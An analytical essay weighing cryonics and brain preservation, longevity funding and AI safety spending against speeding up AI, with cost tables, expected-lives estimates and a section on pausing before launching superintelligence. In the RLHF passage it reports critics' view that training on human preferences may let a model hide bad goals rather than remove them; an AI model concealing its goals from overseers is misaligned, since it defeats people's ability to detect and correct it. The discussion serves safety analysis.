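Bostrom points out that new medicines have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so even a good treatment discovered by an AI might not help quickly. A treatment that begins trials today may come too late for someone who is already 85. Kurzweil still expects escape velocity in the early 2030s. If he is right, most 60-year-olds alive now will reach it with ordinary medical care. There is no evidence that supplements would help the others live long enough if it comes later.

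### How to preserve a person

Cryonics is meant for people who die before either a cure for aging or a Singularity arrives. According to Tomorrow.bio's *The Cryopreservation Guide*, once a doctor has declared the patient legally dead, a team cools the body as quickly as possible, supplies the brain with oxygen and replaces the blood with a cryoprotectant. This is a kind of antifreeze that lets the tissue harden like glass instead of filling with ice. The body then goes into a tank of liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Song and Dever explain in *Brain Freeze* that each 10°C of cooling roughly halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, a brain would change about as much in a century in the tank as in five minutes at body temperature.

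Most of the damage happens before storage. When blood stops flowing, the brain's small vessels swell and clot, and the antifreeze can no longer get through. In *Nectome*, a 2026 study of a preservation company, Harms says that within about 15 minutes at normal temperatures, most of the brain is permanently cut off. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and has a contract with Alcor, one of the two largest cryonics organisations. Even so, Harms puts the chance that a typical customer's brain gets enough antifreeze in the most important regions at only 15 percent. Harms thinks most customers wait more than a day between legal death and preservation.

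A cryonics team can respond quickly if the patient is nearby. In April 2026 a car struck R. Michael Perry, a 78-year-old writer who had worked at Alcor since 1987. The Cryonics Society reports that Alcor's team stood by while he was in intensive care and took him to its facility immediately after he died the next morning. But a person who dies suddenly and alone may not be found for hours.

Nectome, the company Harms visited, tries to solve this problem by planning the procedure in advance. It accepts only terminally ill people who use legal medical aid in dying. In *Less Dead* (2026), its founder Aurelia Song says preservation must start within twelve minutes of death. The team pumps in a fixative that locks proteins in place, then a cryoprotectant, and stores the body at −32°C. In 2026 the company's researchers used the method to preserve the fine structure of a whole pig brain, though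 Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) calls claims about revival "highly speculative".

Fixation keeps the brain's structure intact but makes the original tissue much harder to restart. The most likely route to revival is then whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think and remember as its owner did. People who don't believe such a copy would be them have more reason to choose cryonics without fixation. Others hope that future machines could repair a fixed brain molecule by molecule.

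### What it costs

In September 2025, *The Total Cost of Biostasis* compared prices at five providers and warned that the cheapest advertised fees don't cover the team that waits at the bedside. The table uses newer prices where providers have changed them, including those in Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services*.

| Provider | Whole body | Head or brain only | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
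| Alcor | $220,000 | $80,000 | Included |
| Tomorrow Biostasis | €200,000 | €75,000 | Included |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 for lifetime members | Not offered | About $78,000 extra |
| Sparks | $100,000 | $45,000 | Included in the continental United States |
| Nectome | $250,000 | Not offered | None; planned deaths only |

Much of the money pays for storage. In 2022, Alcor charged $200,000 for a whole body, and its *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* allotted $115,000 of that to a trust that looks after patients indefinitely. Alcor also charges annual dues of about $450 for a 30-year-old and $900 for a 60-year-old.

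Most customers pay through life insurance. Harms pays about $250 a year for $250,000 of coverage that lasts until 2042. The premium is low because few young people die, which also makes preservation unlikely to help them. Leaving aside dues and the insurer's profit, a given chance of revival costs the same at every age for anyone who pays only at death.

Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias that cryonics was worth buying even with a 5 percent chance of success. At Alcor's present price for a whole body, a 5 percent chance works out at $4.4 million per expected revival. If a year of life is worth $250,000, as Jones assumes for Americans, the purchase pays off when revival brings at least 18 more years. At a 1 percent chance, revival would have to bring 88. Cryonics is therefore worth the price for people who expect a successful Singularity to give them centuries, as long as they don't heavily discount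 later years and the chance of success really is a few percent.

### The chain of conditions

Hanson thought cryonics was more likely than not to work. He reasoned that a frozen brain hardly changes for thousands of years, so cryonics requires that freezing leave enough information to reconstruct the person and that someone eventually develop brain emulation. Yudkowsky agreed in *You Only Live Twice* (2008), writing that filling someone with antifreeze and cooling them in liquid nitrogen "is not a secure way to erase a person". He compared freezing a brain to overwriting a hard drive, from which a specialist might still recover the files, and argued that a future technology might similarly recover a person from damage that looks hopeless today.

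That argument shows only that recovery is hard to rule out. One commenter replied that a frozen brain might be as unreadable as a letter dissolved in acid, and another disputed the claim that specialists can recover overwritten files. Yudkowsky's supporters had better evidence from surgery, where patients are sometimes cooled until their brains show almost no electrical activity and still have their memories when they warm up. Long-term memory must therefore depend on something more stable than ongoing activity, though this doesn't mean it survives antifreeze, fixative or hours without oxygen.

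*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how much would survive in a brain preserved by fixation and cold under ideal conditions. Their median estimate was a 41 percent chance that someone could in principle decode at least some long-term memories from such a brain. But they disagreed deeply, with answers clustering around 10 percent and 75 percent. They gave a median chance of about 40 percent that a preserved brain could hold enough information for a working emulation, and they expected the first human emulation around 2125.

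The survey is useful, but only about 7 percent of the general neuroscientists and 12 percent of the memory specialists who received it responded, and Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation. The date of 2125 may be far too late if a superintelligence does the research.

Other scientists are more dismissive. Holger Reinsch, who heads a refrigeration research centre in Dresden, told Fortune (2024) that the limit for keeping preserved tissue alive was a frog's heart the size of a fingernail, and advised against cryonics. His objection matters most to people who want their original bodies back, since emulation would not require living tissue. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who founded a prize for brain preservation, raised a more serious objection in 2015. He wanted companies to stop selling the service until they had shown in animals that it preserved the brain's fine structure.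 Song and a colleague later won his prize with fixation, but nobody has won it with ordinary cryonics.

One can estimate the chance that the whole chain holds by multiplying the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. This product should exclude whether civilisation survives and whether the Singularity goes well, because *a* and *g* already include them.

| Condition | Sceptic | Emergency cryonics | Planned fixation | Optimist |
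|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team preserves the brain well | 5% | 15% | 56% | 70% |
| The brain still holds enough of the person | 10% | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Storage lasts until revival is possible | 70% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Someone revives the person | 50% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| All four | 0.2% | 4% | 16% | 47% |

The 15 percent comes from Harms. The 40 percent comes from the survey, which covered an ideal procedure. Ordinary cryonics preserves fine structure less well, so its true figure may be lower. The 56 percent assumes that three-quarters of people die in a way that allows planning, which is Harms's guess for the United States, and that the procedure then works three-quarters of the time. Harms sees a 45 percent chance that the procedure will fail at least a quarter of the time, since Nectome had not yet tried it on a dying person. The remaining numbers are illustrative.

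Storage is much less of a problem if the Singularity comes early. If an organisation has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its patients, they have a 90 percent chance of still being there after ten years but only a 37 percent chance after a century. Someone must also want to revive them. A civilisation with a friendly superintelligence would probably have the resources, and Yudkowsky expects future people to care about those who can still be saved. Some readers worried about waking in a terrible world. Nectome lets its customers ask for cremation if the future looks dangerous enough, though the cremation would have to happen before anyone hostile got control of the body.

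An 85-year-old man has only an 18 percent chance of living to see a Singularity that is ten years away. A 16 percent chance of revival would add about 13 percentage points to his chance of seeing it. A 30-year-old man would gain about a tenth of a point from emergency cryonics. He could not count on planned fixation, because death at his age is often sudden.

### How preservation makes delay cheaper

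If preservation works, some people who die before the Singularity are not lost. Suppose a share *f* of the dying choose preservation and a share *q* of those recover. The permanent loss from a day's delay then falls from 170,000 people to 170,000 × (1 − *fq*). With universal preservation and a 16 percent chance of success, the expected loss would be about 143,000.

The same factor reduces the mortality hazard in Bostrom's waiting-time formula. At the actual death rate, and with research cutting the transition risk by 10 percent a year, preserving everyone would lower the launch threshold from about 6 percent to about 5 percent if 16 percent of them recovered. That would justify waiting nearly two more years. If half recovered, the threshold would fall to just under 3 percent, and the extra wait would be about seven years.

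Cryonics organisations now preserve fewer than 50 of the about 62 million people who die each year. Song hopes that Nectome will preserve thousands a year within a few years, but Harms is 94 percent confident that this is too optimistic. Preserving everyone at Sparks's price of $45,000 would cost $2.8 trillion a year, more than 2 percent of the world's output. The price would probably fall at that scale, since Harms estimates that the energy to store each person in a large cold store could cost less than $10 a year. Hiring enough surgical teams and persuading families would be harder.

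Preservation could also make old people, who have the strongest interest in haste, some of the most willing to wait. Once preserved, an 85-year-old would lose their chance only if storage failed or the Singularity went badly. If storage has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year, they should prefer to wait until the transition risk is below 5 percent, rather than just under 50 percent without preservation. Their preferences would change only if they trusted the procedure enough to rely on it before they died.

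Harms thinks that even limited use of preservation might reduce the pressure to rush. If the head of an AI company had a child with cancer, or a head of state received a terminal diagnosis, they might gamble on building superintelligence quickly because it seemed the only hope. A credible way to preserve the patient would give them another hope. This could matter long before preservation was common, since only a few people control the pace of AI. It would also work even if preservation doesn't save anyone, but then people who accept a delay because of it will have given up their best chance of survival for nothing.

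A cure for aging would reduce the harm of delay more directly, and people could take it into account before it arrived. Bostrom argues that a foreseeable fall in mortality immediately raises the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence. In his example of a 50-year wait, people would face roughly five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, for the same total risk of death as nine and a half years at the present rate.

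Other assumptions can limit the extra wait. When Bostrom discounts later years at 3 percent, the best pause lengthens only modestly even if mortality falls immediately to the level of healthy 20-year-olds. Most of the safety gains in that model come soon after researchers have the finished system to study, and impatient people don't want to wait decades for the rest. Giving priority to the worst-off could also favour speed, since people who would die just before the cure arrived would lose far more than those who lived to receive it.

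## How much does an extra dollar change speed, safety and survival?

Spending $250,000 might raise an 85-year-old's chance of seeing the Singularity by 13 percentage points. If he gave the money to safety research instead, it would raise his own chance by a tiny fraction of a point, but would do the same for eight billion other people. Comparing the two uses requires an estimate of leverage, which is how much one extra unit of resources advances a goal, given what others already spend on it.

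Leverage depends on a gift's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. If a donor pays for a safety project that a foundation was about to fund, the project goes ahead either way, and the gift's effect is whatever the foundation does with the money it saved. A gift can also have more leverage if it releases money that someone else has offered on conditions. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, on condition that other funders gave $10 million too. Each outside dollar up to that limit brought in a dollar from Tallinn, but his dollar counts as extra only if he would not otherwise have given it to safety work.

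### The most each target could gain

Suppose civilisation has a 95 percent chance of reaching the Singularity (a), the Singularity has an 80 percent chance of going well (g), and a typical person has a 97 percent chance of living to see it (s), which roughly fits an arrival four years from now at present death rates. The chance that the person benefits is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 74 percent, so extra spending could raise it by at most about 26 percentage points.

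In relative terms, spending that guaranteed arrival, raising a to 1, would increase that chance by about 5 percent. Spending that guaranteed survival would increase it by 3 percent, and spending that guaranteed safety would increase it by 25 percent. Speed has no factor of its own, but at most it could bring the Singularity today, which would remove both the background risk and the deaths during the wait. Even if haste added no danger, this would increase the chance by at most 8.5 percent.

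These ceilings depend on the person. The 60-year-old man who thinks the Singularity might take three, ten or thirty years has a 22 percent chance of dying first. Spending that guaranteed he lived to see it would raise his chance of benefiting by 28 percent, slightly more than perfect safety would. For an 85-year-old man facing a ten-year wait, guaranteed survival would make the chance of benefiting more than five times as high.

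Safety could offer the largest potential gain and still be a poor use of money if extra spending barely reduced the risk. The next step is to find out how much people already spend and what more spending would do.

### What people already spend

Five companies account for much of the world's spending on speed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, together expect to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers, chips and other infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 total for the first four alone at $720 billion to $740 billion. Those four spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*.

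The companies' plans are well documented, but it is much less clear how much of the money brings the Singularity closer. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and many of the new chips will be used to answer customers' questions instead of training better models. But the total also omits Chinese companies and the salaries of AI researchers. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts a far larger total of $2.59 trillion for all AI spending in 2026. That includes $1.43 trillion for infrastructure, but also consulting services and security software, which do little to speed up AI research. Actual spending on speed could be a few hundred billion dollars or well over a trillion.

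Safety spending is much smaller and harder to count. The amounts Manifund expects from outside funders in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with $0.57 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, but that money covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gives it to another to hand out. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is a guess, since the foundation has not published a list of its grants.

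The bulletin's estimates for single funders changed a lot in the few months between an earlier version and the November one. Expected funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, fell from $350 million to $200 million, while expected funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million. Neither version includes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could be as much as all outside funding combined. Total safety spending is therefore plausibly between $1 billion and $5 billion.

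Longevity research has the least reliable totals, because sources disagree on what counts. Lifespan Research Institute's *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025) reports $8.49 billion across 331 deals, in 25 fields that range from cell reprogramming to reproductive health. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the longevity market?* counts only 18 deals worth $577 million in 2024, and a total of $2.2 billion in 2025. A few huge deals can also change a year's total. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Retro Biosciences, partly funded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, was raising $1 billion, whereas the median deal that year was about $12 million.

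More recent figures suggest that investment is growing fast. Longevity.Technology's *Longevity biotech investment 2026* records about $3.74 billion in the first three months of 2026, 56 percent more than a year earlier. Public funding is smaller. The American government's main division for research on the biology of aging gets roughly $346 million a year, according to Wintle's petition for more funding, *Increase NIA Division of Aging Biology Funding to $1 Billion (FY27)*. These totals exclude ordinary medical research, which also keeps people alive.

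On these figures, speed gets about 450 times as much money as safety and about 100 times as much as longevity.

### What an extra million dollars does

The totals make it possible to estimate what an extra $1 million would do for each target. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how much the money achieves. All the assumptions below are guesses except the price of saving a life through charity.

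If 1 percent more spending raises the pace of AI progress by half a percent (an elasticity of 0.5), the growth in the four largest companies' investment between 2025 and 2026 made AI progress about a third faster. An extra $1 million is about 1.2 millionths of $828 billion, so it would raise a year's progress by 0.6 millionths and bring the Singularity forward by about 19 seconds. About 37 people die in that time. With an 80 percent chance that the Singularity goes well, the money would save an expected 30 of them.

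For safety, assume that each doubling of a year's spending cuts the transition risk by one percentage point. This allows for diminishing returns, because each further point costs twice as much as the last. Adding $1 million to $1.85 billion is a small fraction of a doubling:

*log₂(1 + 1/1,850) = 0.00078*

It therefore cuts the risk by 0.00078 percentage points, or about one chance in 128,000. In a population of eight billion, that saves about 62,000 lives in expectation.

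Survival spending can also help strangers. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) noted that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, a million dollars saves about 200 people, mostly in poor countries. For longevity research, we assume that each doubling of funding from the 2024 total of $8.49 billion would prevent 1 percent of one year's deaths.

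| Use of an extra $1 million | Assumption | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI | 1% more spending makes progress 0.5% faster | 30 |
| Longevity research | Each doubling prevents 1% of a year's deaths | 100 |
| Global health charities | $5,000 saves a life | 200 |
| AI safety | Each doubling removes one percentage point of risk | 62,000 |

The longevity figure would be about 1,500 with New Market Pitch's narrower total, because the same million would be a larger share of the field. The charity figure is by far the most certain, and it doesn't depend on a chain of conditions about AI. A child whom a charity saves from malaria may also live to see the Singularity, so this is survival spending too.

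By this estimate, an extra dollar does about 2,000 times as much good when spent on safety as on speed. The two would be equal if doubling safety spending reduced transition risk by only about 0.0005 percentage points. Safety spending would match the health charities if doubling it reduced the risk by about 0.003 percentage points.

Assumptions that favour speed narrow the gap, but safety spending still saves more lives. Suppose that only $100 billion a year advances the most capable AI systems, that increasing this spending by 1 percent speeds progress by a full 1 percent, and that safety spending is already $5 billion. An extra $1 million spent on speed would then bring the Singularity forward by more than five minutes and save about 500 people, while the same amount spent on safety would save 23,000.

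Bringing the Singularity forward by 19 seconds also takes away 19 seconds of safety research, which the table doesn't count. If McAleese is right that a year of research removes about one percentage point of risk, losing that research leads to 48 expected deaths, more than the 30 lives that the speed saves. Some safety work also speeds up AI, which would reduce the safety figure in the same way.

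The gap is wider on the impersonal view, where an earlier singularity helps mainly by shortening the period of background risk. If that risk is 0.083 percent a year, McAleese's figure, $1 million spent on safety raises the chance of a good future about 19,000 times as much as the same sum spent on speed.

Whether another million dollars can do as much as the average million depends on whether good projects lack money. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a small programme, gave $1 million to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so more money could have funded dozens of other projects they considered good. Coefficient, the largest funder, seems to be shorter of people and organisations than of money, since it is asking people to found new safety organisations and offering them anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. If so, a donor with $1 million may achieve more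 with it than a donor with $1 billion would achieve with each million.

### What one person gains

Almost all of the 62,000 lives saved are other people's, so a selfish donor would weigh the spending differently. The donor's own chance of survival improves by only 0.00078 percentage points.

For the 85-year-old man with a ten-year wait, planned preservation costs $250,000 and adds about 10 percentage points to his chance of seeing a Singularity that goes well. Giving the same money to safety research would improve his chance by at most 0.0002 points. Counting only his own odds, preservation is more than 50,000 times as effective. The 30-year-old would gain just a tenth of a point from emergency cryonics, for about $700 a year in dues and insurance, but that is still thousands of times the personal gain from giving the money to safety research.

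Funding speed is also a poor choice for people who care only about themselves. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year has an unusually strong reason to want an early Singularity, but $1 million brings it forward by only 19 seconds. Under the assumptions above, giving the money to safety would help that person about 160 times as much.

A little concern for others is enough to reverse the ranking between survival and safety. Giving the elderly man's $250,000 to safety would save about 16,000 lives in expectation, so he should prefer safety if he values a stranger's survival at more than about 1/150,000 of his own. Most people would say they care at least that much, though many don't spend their money that way.

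A billionaire who already has the best doctors, a safe home and a preservation contract can hardly improve their own odds of survival by spending more on these. Giving $1 billion to safety would improve those odds by about 0.6 percentage points, if the field could use the money as well as the calculation assumes. A 30-year-old billionaire who halved their death rate during a ten-year wait would gain about twice that, but after doing so, giving to safety would be the best remaining way to spend money on their own survival.

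For everyone else, the obstacle is that safety is a public good, which means people benefit whether or not they pay. If 100 million people each gave $10, they would raise the same $1 billion and each gain 0.6 points, a very good return on $10. But any one of them could keep the $10 and lose almost nothing, as long as the others still paid. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes.

### Why speed attracts money without gifts

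Investors can fund AI for profit without caring about the Singularity. CFO Dive reported that when Amazon raised its capital spending in 2025, its chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told investors that AI was a "massive opportunity" with the potential for strong long-term returns. A company that builds a data center can sell its computing power, whereas a safety technique that protects everyone earns its inventor little. AI companies do have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, but only to prevent harms that would drive away customers, lead to lawsuits or threaten the companies' own survival.

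This lowers the counterfactual effect of a gift meant to increase speed. If a project promises a good return, someone will probably finance it without a donor's help. Buying an AI company's shares on the stock market usually does even less, since the money goes to whoever sold the shares.

Extra money also competes for scarce equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to more expensive memory chips. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. When factories can't make chips any faster, an additional buyer partly raises the price and takes chips from other buyers, so the estimate of 19 seconds per million dollars is probably too high.

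Investors could start to provide less money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. The day before the article appeared, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. If funding collapsed, a gift to speed would replace less private money and have more effect. But the donor would still have to compete with companies that could borrow tens of billions of dollars.

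At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the pace for one year would take four times the present spending, or about $2.5 trillion extra. Unlike a donor, the government of a country where much of the AI industry operates might move the date by a year through law, by approving power plants faster or by forbidding the largest training runs. The main drawbacks would be lost growth, enforcement and political conflict, and the government would need to spend little of its research budget. The date would move by less if companies elsewhere carried on.

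At that scale, deaths during the wait become important. With about 62 million deaths a year and an 80 percent chance that the Singularity goes well, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it cuts the transition risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. On the impersonal view, it has to cut the risk by only about 0.07 points. So a government has to consider what researchers will do with the extra year, while a donor choosing where to put $1 million can almost ignore the effect on the Singularity's date.

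It could also pay for more research. Another $1.85 billion is about what the United States spends on defence every 16 hours. If a doubling removes one percentage point, that sum would achieve as much as a year's delay does by McAleese's estimate, without the deaths that would occur during the delay.

The difference between the two sums matters to donors who try to influence governments. If $1 million spent on lobbying raised the chance of a one-year change by one in 100,000, it would move the expected date by more than five minutes, about 17 times as far as the same money spent on chips. People who want to delay AI have the same reason to lobby as people who want to speed it up.

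### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones values each life saved at about $10 million, as American agencies do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger will arrive in the next 10 to 20 years, people should be willing to pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year to remove it entirely. These figures give no weight to future generations.

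Jones compares this with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and Americans responded by cutting back economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts believe that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. Jones concedes that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was fairly short and nobody knows whether losing 4 percent was the right response. People also had good reason to think staying at home would reduce infections, whereas with AI the main doubt is about what effect the spending would have.

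To include that doubt, Jones builds a model in which people spend part of their income on safety for ten years and then face the danger once. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. After *y* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

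*1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ʸ)*

Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, optimal spending falls to 5.9 percent. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and in 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it.

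The recommended shares look too high on the paper's own figures. Paying 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The reason appears to be that the model counts only one year of lost consumption, although people pay for ten. If it counted all ten, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

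That doesn't refute the case for more spending, because the baseline is extremely pessimistic about how much the first dollars would achieve. Under it, roughly $29 trillion, a year of American GDP, would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At that rate, an extra $1 million would save about one life worldwide, instead of the 62,000 in the table above, and would do far more good at the health charities. The true effect could lie almost anywhere between these figures, but it is hard to believe that a field which spends less than $2 billion a year has already used up every way to reduce risk at a lower cost than Jones's baseline implies.

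A simpler test, which doesn't need the model, compares the cost of safety spending with the value of the lives it could save. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $2.9 trillion, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.09 percentage points, about a twelfth of the 1 percent that Jones assumes. The $1.85 billion that outside funders expect to give this year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in 1.8 million. Current spending easily passes this test unless safety work is close to useless, but spending 1 percent of GDP passes only if researchers can find good uses for $290 billion a year.

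Impatient_Longtermist put global safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and calculated that the United States alone should spend at least 3,000 times as much. By Manifund's figures for 2026, 1 percent of American GDP is now only about 160 times actual spending. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research as one way to close the gap. A 1 percent tax on the five companies' planned investment would slow AI slightly and raise about $8 billion, more than four times what outside funders expect to give.

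### Could safety money do nothing, or do harm?

Holden Karnofsky took existential risk seriously, but his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was the most influential early case against giving to AI safety. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, and explained why it would not recommend the institute, which Yudkowsky had founded. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it had one, it would increase that risk.

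The Institute wanted to work out in advance which goals a superintelligence should have. Karnofsky imagined that it succeeded, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people found no mistake in its argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred AI that worked like Google Maps, which shows the driver the best route but takes no action itself. Such a "tool" would be safer than an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and could help researchers study how to build a safe agent. The Institute might be steering people towards the more dangerous design by encouraging them to build agents.

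He also expected later technology to make the Institute's theories irrelevant, and compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He worried about the organisation too, because it had published little and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of about $541,000. He suggested that donors put their money aside in a fund for reducing existential risk, and thought this would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving it to the Institute.

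The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that safe superintelligence was very hard to build but thought not trying would be worse. He argued that a tool could also have hidden dangers, so its designers would need the same expertise. He also thought agents would be so useful that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He wanted to train experts who could judge which research would still matter as AI changed, which he thought would answer the worry about irrelevance.

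Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the Institute. It had strengthened its financial controls and won court judgments against the two former employees who had taken the money. It had done little research because it first had to find donors and talented people. He argued that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had supporters and had learned how to run an unusual charity. A donor who put money aside in a fund would also depend on the fund's administrator, who has no legal duty to spend it as the donor wishes.

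Later events support each of them on some points. Companies now sell agents as fast as they can build them, as Muehlhauser expected. But AI systems that mostly answered questions came first. Researchers also now test their ideas on working models, which gives them the kind of feedback Karnofsky wanted. Developers train those models on huge amounts of data and do not write the models' goals as a formula, so much of the early theory has found little direct use. Its indirect effects are harder to judge, because the Institute also persuaded many people to work on the problem.

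Karnofsky objected to one organisation and its approach, but he called reducing existential risk a promising cause. GiveWell's partnership with the foundation Good Ventures later grew into Coefficient Giving, now the largest outside funder of AI safety. That shows a change in funders' confidence more than a measured success, since nobody can yet say how many percentage points of risk their grants have removed.

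Funders still worry about doing harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers asked a panel of outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed. The fund recommended 115 grants in its main round that year, so disputed proposals were a substantial part of what it considered.

Someone choosing between safety projects should care more about whether a project might backfire than about whether it might achieve nothing. If 99 percent of safety spending achieved nothing and the rest worked as assumed, $1 million would still save about 620 expected lives, some 20 times as many as spending it on speed. But if a project is as likely to add a given amount of risk as to remove it, its expected benefit is zero, however large the stakes. If it is even slightly more likely to add risk, funding it is far worse than wasting the money, because the risk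 falls on eight billion people.

Karnofsky also rejected the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance" of success would justify a gift when the stakes are so high. Muehlhauser saw problems in Karnofsky's reasoning on this point, but said that the Institute in any case argued that the probability of a large impact was not tiny. The chance that $1 million buys, one in 128,000, is small only because $1 million is a small part of the field's budget, just as one vote rarely decides an election although all the votes together do. The case for giving would rest on the bad argument Karnofsky rejected if safety research as a whole had only an infinitesimal chance of reducing the risk.

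## When does changing the pace of AI make it safer?

It is hard to change either the pace or the safety of AI without affecting the other. Safety research can make AI more capable, which brings the Singularity forward. Slowing AI down can lower or raise the transition risk, depending on which work slows, when it slows and what people do with the extra time.

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

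For AI, this makes the gap between building superintelligence and learning to control it more important than the date of either. Suppose a company will build superintelligence in four years, but researchers need six years to learn how to control it. Speeding up the company by a year widens the gap from two years to three, and speeding up safety research by a year narrows it to one. Speeding up both by a year leaves the gap at two.

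### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

The best-known example of research that both improves safety and speeds up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly because nobody can write down a formula for what people want. The method also made language models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Later that year it used the method in ChatGPT, whose success set off a surge of investment in AI.

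Christiano defended the work on human feedback in 2023. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, because developers could have made nearly as good a product by training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that holding the method back would have hidden what models could already do and made later progress more abrupt. Critics replied that ChatGPT had drawn money and talent into a race. Some added that the method trains a model to give answers people like, which may hide bad goals rather than remove them.

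Nobody can observe what would have happened without the technique, but we can estimate how much risk it must remove to be worthwhile. If a year of research removes one percentage point of transition risk, as McAleese guesses, then a technique that brings the Singularity forward by three months prevents research that would have removed a quarter of a point. On the impersonal view, the technique is worthwhile if it removes at least that much risk itself. On the person-affecting view, it can remove somewhat less, because an earlier Singularity also saves lives.

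### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research may be much more productive at some times than at others. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and theory. Once it exists, they can test the real thing in a confined setting and use it to help with their work. Later they run out of easy problems. Bostrom builds these stages into his 2026 model. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk:

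| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First months with the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| The next year | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling |

For people now alive, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after building the system and then launch, when the risk is about 20 percent. The first 3.6 months of the pause remove almost 12 percentage points of risk and the following year removes nearly 7, but another year would remove only 1. The best pause is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 5 percent risk, 2.2 years if the risk is 80 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent. These results assume that people discount later years at 3 percent, dislike risk moderately and expect life after a Singularity to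 be twice as good.

If people could also choose how fast to build the system, the best choice in the 50 percent case of Bostrom's model would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The system would launch five years earlier, but the risk would be 26 percent instead of 20. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the 80 percent case, building the system faster brings no benefit.

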